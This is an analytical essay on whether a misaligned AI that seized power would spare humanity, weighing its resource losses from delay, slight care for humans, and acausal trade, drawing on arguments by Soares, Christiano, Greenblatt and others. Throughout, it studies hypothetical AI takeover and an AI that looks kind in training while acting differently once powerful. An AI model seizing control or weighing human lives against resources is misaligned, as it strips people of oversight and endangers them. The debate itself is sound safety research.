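# Why a Misaligned AI Might Spare Humanity: Care for Humans and Acausal Trade

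## What would an AI lose by leaving humans alive?

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Researchers who agree that a takeover by such an AI would be a disaster disagree about whether anyone would survive it. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them all, since it could put everything they live on to other uses. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied in a comment that Soares should put numbers on the argument. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by letting humanity die, so even a very faint reason to keep people alive could outweigh the gain.

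Since then, the debate has focused on two reasons an AI might spare humanity. It might care about humans a little, or agents it can never meet might reward it for sparing humans. Neither would give humanity back control of its future, a loss that Christiano and Soares both regard as grave in itself. Christiano wrote that, beyond the question of who literally dies, he cares a lot about humanity building a flourishing civilisation. Soares has thought little about whether people might live on in some alien zoo, because he cares so much more about what happens to the rest of the universe.

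### Takeover, survival and death

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the fullest definitions in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all the power of the civilisation that began on Earth. He excludes cases where some group of humans controls the AIs, where the AIs buy their power from humans and largely keep their side of the deal, and where digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of the power. In the remaining cases, humans survive only if the AIs let them.

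The hard cases in defining survival mostly involve uploading, which is copying a person's mind from the brain and running it on a computer. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person agrees to it or would be content with it on reflection. He also counts forced alteration as death, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. A person whose brain scan is stored but never run also counts as dead, though he expects an AI that had scanned people would run the scans if it had any motive to, because running them takes almost no resources. He defines extinction as every human in this universe being dead in one of these senses within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Simulating new humans later does not undo it, and people who knowingly choose to end or remake themselves do not count towards it.

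Soares uses a different definition of survival. He finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he calls such outcomes "exotic afterlives" and still warns people that they will die. He also doesn't think an AI would be sparing humanity if it built an improved imitation of humans to suit its own taste. Two people can therefore expect the same behavior from an AI and still give different odds of death.

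### Death as a by-product

An AI with all the power and no reason to spare anyone could kill people without wanting them dead. Soares's first example is that it could burn the living world for energy. By a figure he gives from memory, burning a square metre of it releases about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same patch, which the AI could use to build its first space probes sooner. The Sun holds far more energy, but the AI can take both, and the biosphere is worth burning as long as it yields more energy than harvesting it consumes. If the AI then encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches all the light, whatever is left on Earth freezes.

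Christiano accepts that people would die in such a world, but he expects the by-products of rapid industrial growth to wreck the climate before a Dyson sphere could kill them. Greenblatt refers to the same danger when he lists boiling oceans among the ways growth could kill people.

Waste heat from an AI's machines could eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and energy from fuel or nuclear reactions adds to the heat the Earth gets from the Sun. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Sunlight supplies roughly 240. They find that an Earth-like planet would stop being habitable within about a thousand years if energy use grew by 1% a year.

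Automated industry might grow much faster than that. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that physical output would double roughly every year if machines did all the work. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* gives the same doubling time, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, but the two estimates share a method, so they hardly confirm each other. If waste heat also doubled every year, Balbi and Lingam's energy-balance formula implies that the Earth's average surface would warm by about 12°C in ten years and be hotter than boiling water after fourteen. The formula is crude and leaves out most of what a real climate would do, but because the heat doubles every year, a tenfold error in it would move the date by little more than three years.

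An AI could avoid all this by moving its heavy industry off the planet in time, or by sheltering people before the worst of it. Doing so would account for most of what the AI would lose by letting humanity survive.

### Sunlight, a planet, a year

Sunlight is the easiest loss to calculate. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) imagines an AI that leaves a hole in its Dyson sphere so that light still reaches Earth. He puts the loss at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, a little less than one part in two billion. The geometry supports this figure, since Earth's disc covers that fraction of a sphere drawn around the Sun at Earth's distance.

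But that is a share of one star, and an AI that could spread through the universe would have a great many. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021), a philosopher then at Oxford, calculates the region that anything leaving Earth today could ever affect. It is a sphere 16.5 billion light years in radius, containing some 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. He estimates the starlight in that region at about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, while Earth intercepts 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. By leaving the hole in the Dyson sphere, the AI would therefore lose 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the total. As raw material, Earth is less than 10⁻²⁶ of the mass in those stars. Even if the AI gave people a whole star, it would give up at most one part in 10²¹ of what it could have.

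An AI would lose far more from delay. If it were in a hurry, it would build its first factories and probes from the nearest material, which is Earth, and every concession to the people living there slows it down. As space expands, galaxies at the edge of the reachable region move permanently out of range. Ord finds that the radius of this region shrinks by about one light year each year. Since volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the fraction of volume lost is three times the fraction of radius lost, or 3 divided by 16.5 billion. That is one part in 5.5 billion, which he rounds to 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. A month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 66 billion. Slower spacecraft reach fewer galaxies, but at speeds above about 2% of the speed of light they lose nearly the same proportion by waiting.

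These figures support Greenblatt's. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would lose well below a billionth of its eventual resources. On Ord's numbers, a full year's delay would lose it under a fifth of a billionth. Preserving Earth as a living planet, while most growth happens in space, would delay the AI longer. Greenblatt allows up to three years for this, which comes to a loss of a little over half a billionth.

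The lengths of the delays are guesses. Christiano also guessed "more like a month than a year", and thought that on Soares's own assumptions about how fast an AI would advance, the delay should be hours or days. Neither he nor Greenblatt derives the month from a model of industrial growth. But the conclusion holds even if the delay is much longer than they guessed, because the AI would have to be delayed five and a half years to lose a billionth, and more than five thousand years to lose a millionth.

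Greenblatt suggests that an AI would lose about a trillionth of its resources, perhaps less, by keeping people alive only as uploads. By Ord's arithmetic, a two-day delay would lose the same share. In reply to a commenter, Greenblatt said that the main loss from uploading also comes from delay, because the AI has to round people up and scan them, and that this looks likely to take about as long as getting them into shelters. If so, his estimate holds only if the AI can scan eight billion brains in a couple of days. If scanning took a month, the loss would be fifteen times as large, and uploading would lose most of its advantage over keeping people alive in their bodies.

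All of this assumes the standard cosmology, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating because dark energy has a constant density. Ord notes that this assumption could fail. If the acceleration died away, there might be no final limit on what an AI could reach, and the shares above would need recalculating. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion would tear matter apart within a finite time, and losing a year could matter more.

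### Rivals in space

Ord's estimate of the yearly loss assumes that the AI has no competitors. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), AI safety researcher Dávid Matolcsi considers alien civilisations that may be expanding towards Earth and would take whatever the AI is late to reach. He estimates that the nearest is at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one would already have conquered Earth. He infers that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of what it would otherwise get.

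That figure is right for the radius but too low for the volume. Suppose rivals surround the AI at a distance of 100 million light years, and everyone starts expanding now at close to the speed of light. The fronts meet halfway, 50 million light years out. If the AI starts a year late, they meet half a light year closer to it, which shrinks the radius of its territory by one part in 100 million. The volume shrinks by about three times that fraction, or about one part in 33 million.

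Changing other assumptions can raise or lower the estimate. If expansion happens at a third of the speed of light or less, Matolcsi's upper bound still holds, because a year's delay loses less territory. If the aliens have a head start, the AI's territory is smaller and each year of delay loses a larger share of it. The distance to the aliens is also uncertain, since the estimate rests on little more than the fact that none have arrived yet.

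The correction also somewhat weakens Greenblatt's estimate. With rivals this close, an AI would lose about 2.5 billionths from even a month's delay, more than the billionth he allows. The correction affects Matolcsi's case less. He considers compensating an AI for its losses and supposes that people could offer around one part in ten million, which is now three times the loss from a year's delay instead of ten times.

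| What the AI gives up | Share of what it could ever have |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of all starlight |
| Earth, as raw material | under 10⁻²⁶ of the mass in stars |
| One star | 10⁻²¹ or less |
| Enough to keep people as uploads (Greenblatt) | about 10⁻¹² |
| A month's delay, no rivals | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A year's delay, no rivals | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A year's delay, rivals 100 million light years away | about 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

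An AI that left humans alive would also have to guard against them. Soares points out that a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them is easier than policing them forever. Christiano replies that policing humans would take a negligible share of a very powerful AI's resources. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

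The prices in the table are for a patient AI with no competitor on Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI which heavily discounts the future could find a month's delay very expensive, although such an AI would also have less to gain from taking over and more reason to accept a deal with humans. Competition is the more worrying exception. When several AIs are racing one another, a few days' lead might decide who ends up with most of the universe, even though the same few days are worth almost nothing to the AIs taken together. Christiano considers this the likeliest way for humanity to die after a takeover. (Killing people in order to win power in the first place is a separate danger, with its own odds.)

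### The $77 question

Yudkowsky's essay responds to a claim common among "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible. They say the solar system is so large that a superintelligence will have no use for Earth and will leave it alone. Yudkowsky compares the superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he gives as $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light, applied to that fortune, comes to $77. Arnault will not send you $77 just because he would not miss it.

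Commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One put the total at about $100 million, more than a million times the amount requested in Yudkowsky's example. Another thought the analogy was poor because humanity would be asking to keep something it already has.

In a follow-up, Yudkowsky said he had never meant to deny Arnault's generosity. The comparison is about spending money on goals that are not one's own. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted it, but that desire would almost entirely explain the purchase. If he spent $77 at a time on random things, he would be unlikely to buy any particular one, because he would run out of money before his three-billionth purchase and there are far more things than that to buy. Similarly, an AI that wanted people alive would hardly need a large solar system, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of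 the sunlight that reaches Earth.

The argument works against its target. An AI with no interest in humans has no reason to give up even a little sunlight for them, and a hole in its Dyson sphere would leave it slightly worse off. But the comparison with Arnault cannot establish that an AI would have no such interest, and his donations show that someone with a modest interest in a cause may spend far more than $77 on it. Soares's essay likewise explains only what a wholly indifferent AI would do, and he leaves his reasons for expecting indifference to other work. Christiano thinks this skips the central question. He argues that because sparing humans would take so few resources, even a tiny preference about them will decide whether they survive, including a tiny preference for having them gone.

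Some argue that humans could pay an AI for the sunlight they need. They appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that a country which is better at producing everything still gains by trading with one that is worse. Yudkowsky accepts the principle but denies that it helps, because it compares trading with not trading and assumes that both parties continue to exist. It doesn't guarantee that humans could use a given amount of sunlight to make something an AI values more than what the AI could make with it. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

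### Where a reason might come from

With ordinary trade ruled out, an AI might still spare humans for two reasons. The first is that it may care slightly about them, meaning that it would spend a tiny share of its resources, such as a billionth or a trillionth, on what existing weaker beings want. Christiano thinks this fairly likely, partly because a mind's preferences form in messy ways and humans would have been prominent in the AI's history. The second is that someone else may care about humans and reward the AI for sparing them. That could be an alien civilisation the AI eventually meets, or an agent it can never meet or exchange signals with. A deal with an agent of the latter kind is called acausal trade. Each side does its part because it predicts that the other's conduct depends on its own. Greenblatt considers both care and trade plausible, and in a later comment he guessed that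 trade accounts for about 60% of his hope and the AI's own care for 40%.

How strong an AI's reason to spare humans must be depends on how it values additional wealth. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes illustrated this with a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, when both sell for the same price. If the hundredth peach is worth as much to the shopper as the first (linear returns), the shopper spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. With diminishing returns, each further peach is worth less than the one before, and the shopper buys an apple once the next peach is worth less than five cents.

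Suppose an AI would lose three galaxies by delaying its expansion for a year to spare humanity. If it has linear returns, those galaxies are worth the same to it whether it owns ten or 20 billion. An AI with diminishing returns might instead value its holdings by their natural logarithm. Losing three galaxies out of ten would then reduce that value by 0.36 units, but losing three out of 20 billion would reduce it by only 0.00000000015 units. With 20 billion galaxies, this AI will wait the year if it values people's survival at even a billionth of a unit. The linear AI will wait only if it values humanity more than three galaxies.

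## Why might a misaligned AI care about humans at all?

An AI could end up caring slightly about humans even if nobody succeeded in making it care. Christiano argued for this in a second exchange with Soares in 2023, starting from how people treat weaker creatures. People enjoy having cows around, a taste that some improved cow-shaped object might satisfy better, but they also care a little whether the actual cows get what they want.

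Christiano calls this slight care "kindness" and measures it as a share of an agent's resources. Soares prefers "pseudokindness" because he thinks the everyday word has too many other connotations. Christiano considers only amounts too small to motivate any real sacrifice, and he leaves aside AIs that dislike humans or want something incompatible with human survival. He disputes the claim that an AI would care so little either way that it would use people for their atoms.

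### What people spend on the weak

Christiano thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, which makes a millionth about $100 million. The largest animal charities each spend more than that. He also thinks most societies would spend far more than $100 on stranger goals, such as treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

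Greenblatt estimates that an AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to humans could probably keep them physically alive, and that a trillionth might be enough to keep them as uploads. An AI could therefore be a thousand times less kind than the humans Christiano describes and still probably keep people physically alive, or a million times less kind and perhaps keep them as uploads.

Readers of the exchange questioned Christiano's figure of a millionth for humans. One pointed out that people spend vastly more on eating animals than on protecting them. Christiano's argument allows for this, since he says people kill cows to get something they want, and claims only that they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Another reader noted that people's kindness often doesn't extend beyond their own group, and that many have felt none for animals or outsiders. This is a bigger problem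 for Christiano's argument, because his figure is for humanity as a whole, and a single AI might resemble one of the people who care less than average.

Soares doubts that humans pass Christiano's test. He guesses that if people met a young alien species, they would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship instead of fulfilling the desires the aliens already had. This is mainly a reason to doubt that an AI's care would be of a useful kind, and it leaves open whether an AI would care at all.

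### From one kind mind to another

*The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* argues that humans are the only general intelligence we know of, and they turned out all right. Christiano draws a weaker conclusion from the human example. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth. Anyone that confident expects AIs to be at least a million times less kind than humans, and he asked what could make humans so unusual.

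He also claimed that human preferences are a jumble that differs between people and within each person, and that the more separate parts a mind's preferences have, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. Suppose each of a mind's drives has a one in a thousand chance of including some care for weaker beings. A mind with ten independent drives then has a 1% chance of caring at all, while a mind with a thousand has a 63% chance.

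The calculation depends heavily on the drives being independent. If one training process shapes all thousand drives in the same way, they may offer hardly more chances of care for humans than ten would. Having more drives also makes it more likely that the AI could satisfy one of them better with humans gone. Christiano sets such preferences aside for this argument, but a messy mind could easily have them alongside care for humans.

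Christiano also claims that competition would hardly affect such small amounts of care. If two AIs were identical except that one gave a billionth of its resources to weaker beings, and so grew a billionth less in each round of competition, it would be only a tenth of a percent behind after a million rounds. Selection is far too weak to remove or produce care on this scale, so he thinks its presence depends on accidents in how a given type of mind develops.

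One reader replied that AIs will build other AIs over many generations, and that long competition would eliminate any slight care for humans. Another answered that an AI that wants power in the long run can do whatever a pure power-seeker would do and postpone its kindness until it is secure. The second reader conceded an exception if AIs race each other as fast as they can. Protecting people may then mean building huge shelters before the oceans boil, and an AI that cares only at the level of a billionth might not be able to spare the resources. The calculation above doesn't apply to such a race, because the kind AI gives up much more than a billionth.

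### Painting the target afterwards

Any evolved species might assume that whatever it happens to value must be common among minds. This would be like the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. For example, humans like art, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that AIs probably will too, since humans only thought to ask about art because they like it.

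Christiano replies that kindness is different because any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, has reason to wonder whether the AI will kill it. Humans didn't choose the question to suit their own traits, so their kindness is real evidence.

The reply answers the sharpshooter objection but leaves a subtler selection effect. Only a species that can cooperate in very large groups is likely to build an AI. If general goodwill makes such cooperation possible, then nearly every species that builds an AI will be kind, and its kindness will be weak evidence about whether its AI will be kind too. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* attributes human niceness mainly to the kind of social evolution that the philosopher Brian Skyrms described, but an AI doesn't have to get along with a group of equals in order to exist.

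A related objection is that kindness is just one of countless possible goals. If wanting weak creatures to get their way is as random as wanting to fill the universe with some arbitrary pattern (called "squiggles" in these debates), it should make up far less than a trillionth of a mind's preferences. Christiano answers that it makes up more than a millionth of human preferences, so kindness evidently isn't that rare. His argument is the stronger one, because counting conceivable goals doesn't show which ones evolution or training tends to produce.

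*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a more specific reason to distrust the human example. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people's readiness to pick up preferences from almost any idea they come across is a human quirk, perhaps a product of peer pressure and tribal ancestry, and they don't expect AIs to share it. As an example of this readiness, they cite their book's parable about aliens who care intensely about the number of stones in a nest, and expect at least one reader to carry forty-one stones indoors just to prove a point.

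### The accidents that made humans kind

Some people explain kindness to strangers as a misfiring of the care that humans evolved to feel for their children and relatives. Christiano thinks there is little evidence for this. Even if it is true, he says, AIs also go through a kind of selection, for doing what people like and for appearing kind. He says that selection could misfire into real kindness about as easily as love of babies did. He thinks human ancestors had, if anything, stronger incentives to be unkind than AIs do.

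A more technical version of the objection concerns storage space. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection has to fit the instructions for a whole human into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which left no room for complete instructions on how to lie. Genes that built real friends were a simple way to make creatures that looked like good friends. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, adjusts each of a network's billions of parameters directly, so a network has room for a vast number of separate patterns of behaviour. It can learn to look friendly in many different situations without becoming a real friend.

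Christiano answers that people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet still care a little about weak strangers. Human brains had room for these distinctions, so a shortage of space can't fully explain that care. Trained networks have flaws of their own, and he has seen no persuasive argument that those flaws are less likely to produce kindness. Storage does differ, but neither side can say how much of human kindness that difference explains.

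Yudkowsky's own argument combines many such accidents. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, he and Soares start with people wincing when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Early humans needed to predict each other, and their brains were much alike, so the easiest way was to imagine being the other person. They then felt some of the pain they imagined. An AI has no toes and no human-like brain to use as a template, so it has to learn about human pain as an outside observer.

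Accidents of culture also shaped how much humans care about outsiders. Yudkowsky and Soares think the end of most slavery owed something to the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God, and they aren't sure that humanity would have reached the same conclusion without it. They would be saddened, but not shocked, to find that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think an AI is much less likely than an alien to care about us.

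Christiano counted about ten factors that made humans kinder in a longer statement of Yudkowsky's view. They included trading favours, not being smart enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, living among allies, and using empathy to model others. He thinks the length of the list counts against Yudkowsky's conclusion. If ten separate factors each made humans somewhat kinder, other species will have their own mix of such factors, and the totals will tend to average out. It would be more plausible that humans are an extreme case if their kindness had a single, freak cause.

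Whether he is right depends on how the factors combine. Suppose there are ten, and a given species has a one-half chance of having each. If any three are enough to produce some kindness, about 95% of species will have it, but if all ten are necessary, fewer than one in a thousand will. Christiano says the factors on Yudkowsky's list look like separate contributions, and trading favours doesn't obviously require religion. But Yudkowsky and Soares treat empathy as close to indispensable, and if AIs lack an indispensable factor, they won't be kind even if they have the other nine.

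People disagree about how foreign an AI's mind will be. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the human brain and modern neural networks are both fairly general learners, and that AI systems differ from each other mainly because of the data they learn from. If Pope is right, an AI that learns from human writing may be more like humans than its construction suggests.

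### Other ways of getting along

Soares made the fullest case against expecting kindness in *Niceness is unnatural*, a 2022 essay that predates his exchanges with Christiano. He considers the hope that an AI will absorb something like compassion into its core goals if it develops among other agents and is rewarded for playing nicely. As some evidence for this hope, he notes that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, because people can often detect those who only pretend to care, and the pretenders do worse as a result.

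His first reply is that compassion helped human ancestors form alliances, and those with more allies had more children, but compassion is only one way to win allies. An agent can also keep a reputation for honesty, make its thinking easy for others to read, or merge with them completely. The last two were hardly available to early humans but might be quite practical for software.

According to Soares, even minds that adopt some of their neighbours' goals could differ in how far they adopt them, how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating anger them, and how they protect themselves from fakers. Humans have one particular combination of these traits. He expects that a mind with a very different combination would not have anything people would recognise as niceness.

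Soares also worries about what happens when an AI examines its own values. It might be kind when it thinks about a particular person but ruthless when it reasons about strategy in the abstract, then notice the conflict and decide that the strategy is right. Or it might care only about people in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by dropping that care instead of extending it to everyone. He admits that each of these stories is implausible on its own, but argues that small differences in how a mind settles its internal conflicts can lead to enormous differences in what it ends up wanting.

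That sensitivity could also work in humanity's favour. Soares describes a person who loves sneering at a rival group but has a faint doubt about it, and the doubt eventually prevails. A faint kindness might grow in the same way. Christiano doubts that people who thought for long enough would eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing beings. Even if they did, the remaining 1% of a millionth would be ten times the billionth that an AI might need to keep people alive.

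Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks a percentage is the wrong way to describe the loss. People stopped making offerings to the gods of the sky because they came to think there were no such gods, not because they became harsher towards them. A superintelligence might likewise conclude that "existing weak agents" was a confused category and stop caring about such agents. Greenblatt replied that most people, on reflection, would still want to preserve humans or aliens who wished to go on living.

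In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares warns against relying on kindness as the main path to alignment, which would require an AI kind enough to share the future with humanity. Christiano's claim requires only a trace of kindness. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares also says that making an AI care even a tiny bit, at the limit of its abilities and after reflection, is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether. But his four arguments explain why an AI's values would probably differ from human ones, and concluding that those values would include no care for people at all takes a further step.

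### Training that doesn't stop

Christiano found one argument for Yudkowsky's position compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly stupid. If it had kept optimising those motives as humans grew clever, it would eventually have removed much of their kindness, because clever people can work out when kindness benefits them. AI developers, by contrast, keep optimising their systems as the systems become intelligent.

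Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about honesty in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Human ancestors had to seem honest long before they could judge when a lie was safe, and actually caring about honesty was a good way to seem honest. An AI that can already judge its audience well has less need to care about honesty.

Christiano thinks training would remove kindness only if it is a disadvantage in the situations an AI meets during training. He agrees that enough training in which kindness is a serious disadvantage would eventually remove it, so the kind of work developers train for matters. Being kind would do little to hurt the performance of an AI that learns mostly by answering people's questions, but it might hurt an AI that learns by beating ruthless competitors a good deal more. Even then, training can remove only what affects the score. If an AI would spend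 only a trillionth of its resources on kindness, that preference would almost never change what it did in training, so it might survive training that eliminated any stronger kindness.

### Learning from people

AIs learn from humans, which gives them a source of kindness that no alien species would have. Christiano points out that developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, that being kind to people is a very good strategy for an AI during training, and that everyone around an AI expects it to seem kind. He can imagine AIs doubting, in turn, that evolution could have produced a kind creature.

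A language model also learns the concept of kindness from millions of references in human text before its developers begin to reward it for anything, so later training can attach a motive to it. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make early humans want genetic fitness directly because they had no concept of it, so it had to work through substitutes such as hunger and lust.

An AI may have the concept of caring about humans without being motivated to care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has to get drunk to predict what a drunk will say. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* they add that a language model learns to predict all sorts of people, which is different from being any one of them. They compare it to an actress who may play a devoted mother superbly, though her performance reveals little about how she treats children at home.

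Training an AI with rewards might give it motives that training on prediction alone would not, though perhaps the wrong ones. Yudkowsky often compares this to humans' liking for ice cream. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat because their ancestors needed the calories, and people later used technology to make ice cream, which satisfies that taste better than any ancestral food. Condoms similarly let people enjoy sex without reproducing. Developers who reward an AI for pleasing people might make it want the signs that people are pleased. A powerful AI could then produce those signs more efficiently from something other than the humans now alive, or it might keep humans and alter them to its liking.

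Christiano thinks the comparison with evolution proves too little, because human kindness came from pressures that look weaker than those acting on AIs and has outlasted the small tribes in which it arose. Pope objects that developers can penalise a bad substitute when they see one, whereas evolution had no chance to penalise ice cream before it existed. But an AI might be able to build a substitute for living humans only after a takeover, when nobody could penalise it. Experiments on current models can show how well kind behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but none of those situations gives a model the power it would have after a takeover.

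### How far one case can move an estimate

Soares paraphrased Christiano as reasoning that humans turned out to care about other creatures in some reasonable way, so there might be a 50% chance that the next type of mind will too. In this paraphrase, arguments about the peculiarities of human evolution could lower the chance to perhaps 10%, but not to 0.1%. Christiano himself had said that such arguments could bring it down to about 50% or somewhat lower, and that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

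A calculation with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose Anna gives a 99% chance that only one intelligent mind in a thousand has slight care, and a 1% chance that 90% of them do. She therefore gives any particular mind about a 1% chance of caring. She then discovers that humans care, which is 900 times more likely if care is common than if it is rare. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that care is common by this factor of 900, so she is now about 90% sure that it is. She gives the next mind of the same sort an 81% chance of caring.

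But an AI may not be the same sort of mind. If Anna thinks that whatever makes care common or rare in evolved creatures has nothing to do with trained networks, her estimate for AIs stays at 1%. If she is unsure, her estimate lies in between.

| How likely Anna thinks it is that the human case carries over to AIs | Her chance that an AI has slight care |
|---|---|
| 100% | 81% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 9% |
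| 1% | 2% |

Her uncertainty about the underlying rate also matters. Suppose Ben also gives any particular mind a 1% chance of caring, but does so because he is certain that exactly one mind in a hundred cares. Learning that humans care won't change his estimate for other minds, just as rolling one six doesn't change the odds on a die he knows to be fair. Christiano's complaint about Yudkowsky is essentially that he reasons like Ben. Christiano sees no justification for such a narrow range of expectations about minds nobody has met.

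Yudkowsky's list of accidents is best treated as a reason for Anna to move down her table, and the fact that AIs learn from human text as a reason to move up it. But even if she decided that humans were completely irrelevant, she would only return to her starting 1%. To get near zero, she would need to have started far lower, or to know something about how training shapes an AI's motives that rules out care.

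## Would slight care be enough to keep people alive?

Even if the hopeful end of Anna's table is right and the AI cares about humans a little, everyone could still die. The AI might always put its other plans first, care about something other than the people now living, or stop caring about humans once it thinks hard about what it values.

### A share or a ranking

Christiano and Greenblatt both measure care as a share of an agent's resources. If an AI ends up with 20 billion galaxies and sets aside a billionth of what it owns for humans, it will have 20 galaxies to use for them. That is far more than the quarter of a galaxy it would lose through a month's delay. But an agent can care about something without reserving any of its resources for it. The shopper who prefers peaches also likes apples and would take a free one, but never buys any.

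The commenter who brought up the shopper, replying to Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, accused him of assuming that an AI that cares slightly would give up a slight percentage of its resources. If preserving Earth uses a billionth of what the AI could reach, that billionth may be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. To spare Earth, the AI would have to want it preserved more than anything else it could do with those stars. Greenblatt treats the cases where slight care fails as exceptions. The commenter thought the reverse, that slight care fails unless the AI has some extra feature that makes it count.

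Suppose an AI divides all its wealth between its own projects and humans, spending *x* on its projects and *y* on humans. If it maximises *x* + *vy*, where *v* is less than 1, it spends nothing on humans, even if *v* is 0.99. If it maximises (1 − *w*) ln *x* + *w* ln *y*, it spends the fraction *w* of its wealth on humans, however rich it becomes.

Keeping people alive is an all-or-nothing choice for the AI. Consider two AIs that prefer that humans survive. One reserves a billionth of its resources for them. The other values their survival as much as a tenth of a galaxy, or ten billion stars. Each must decide whether to wait a month for people to reach safety, either in our universe or in an imaginary one with a thousandth as many galaxies in the same space.

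| Galaxies within reach | Loss from a month's delay | AI that reserves a billionth | AI that values humanity at a tenth of a galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.25 galaxies | Has 20 to spend, so it waits | Refuses to wait |
| 20 million | 0.00025 galaxies | Has 0.02 to spend, so it waits | Waits |

The AI that refuses values humanity at ten billion stars, but lets everyone die because waiting would lose it 25 billion. It would have waited in the emptier universe, and it would probably also be considerate throughout its training, where nothing at stake is worth as much as a single star. Its developers would therefore struggle to tell it apart from the AI that reserves a share. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, and may not give humanity anything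 once it has more options.

Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means a willingness to give up a little in the decisions an AI actually faces, even after it learns that it has vast resources. He would call the attitude of the AI that refuses a "slight preference". He wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He agrees that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare humans, who are just using some of the matter already. But people often care about more than that. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

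The commenter answered that reserving a share makes sense for humans and for "parliaments of subagents", but is a bad fit for a generic agent trained by reinforcement learning. The parliament is close to one of Christiano's own definitions of kindness. He suggests thinking of a mind as an economy of smaller agents and asking what fraction of them are kind. If the kind agents hold a billionth of the bargaining power and the agents divide the mind's wealth in proportion, the kind ones get a billionth of it however rich the mind becomes. If training instead produces a mind that compares all uses of its resources by a single measure, keeping humans alive has to be worth more to it than the next best use of a quarter of a galaxy.

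Another critic found it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring scale, since that habit would cripple many of its general abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would ignore scale in everything it does, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would keep a fixed budget for one purpose, because the most it could lose is that budget.

The two kinds of AI can see the same facts very differently. One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought that nearly every AI would choose a world with humans over an otherwise identical world without them, because humans are so prominent in training data. But this reader estimated that keeping one person in minimal comfort takes about eight tonnes of matter, which an advanced AI could use to do as much computing in a second as all of today's computers would do in three billion years. The lost computing will stand out to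 an AI that ranks its options, but one that thinks in shares will notice that eight tonnes each for eight billion people is about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

An AI might also fail to act on a preference it has. The commenter with the peaches imagined a model that chooses a little randomly but is more likely to pick the options it likes more. If it has a 1% chance of choosing to preserve Earth in a single quick decision, and has to make the same choice independently at each of five steps, its chance of finishing is one in ten billion. Sheltering humanity would certainly take many steps, but a capable planner doesn't normally reconsider its decision at each one.

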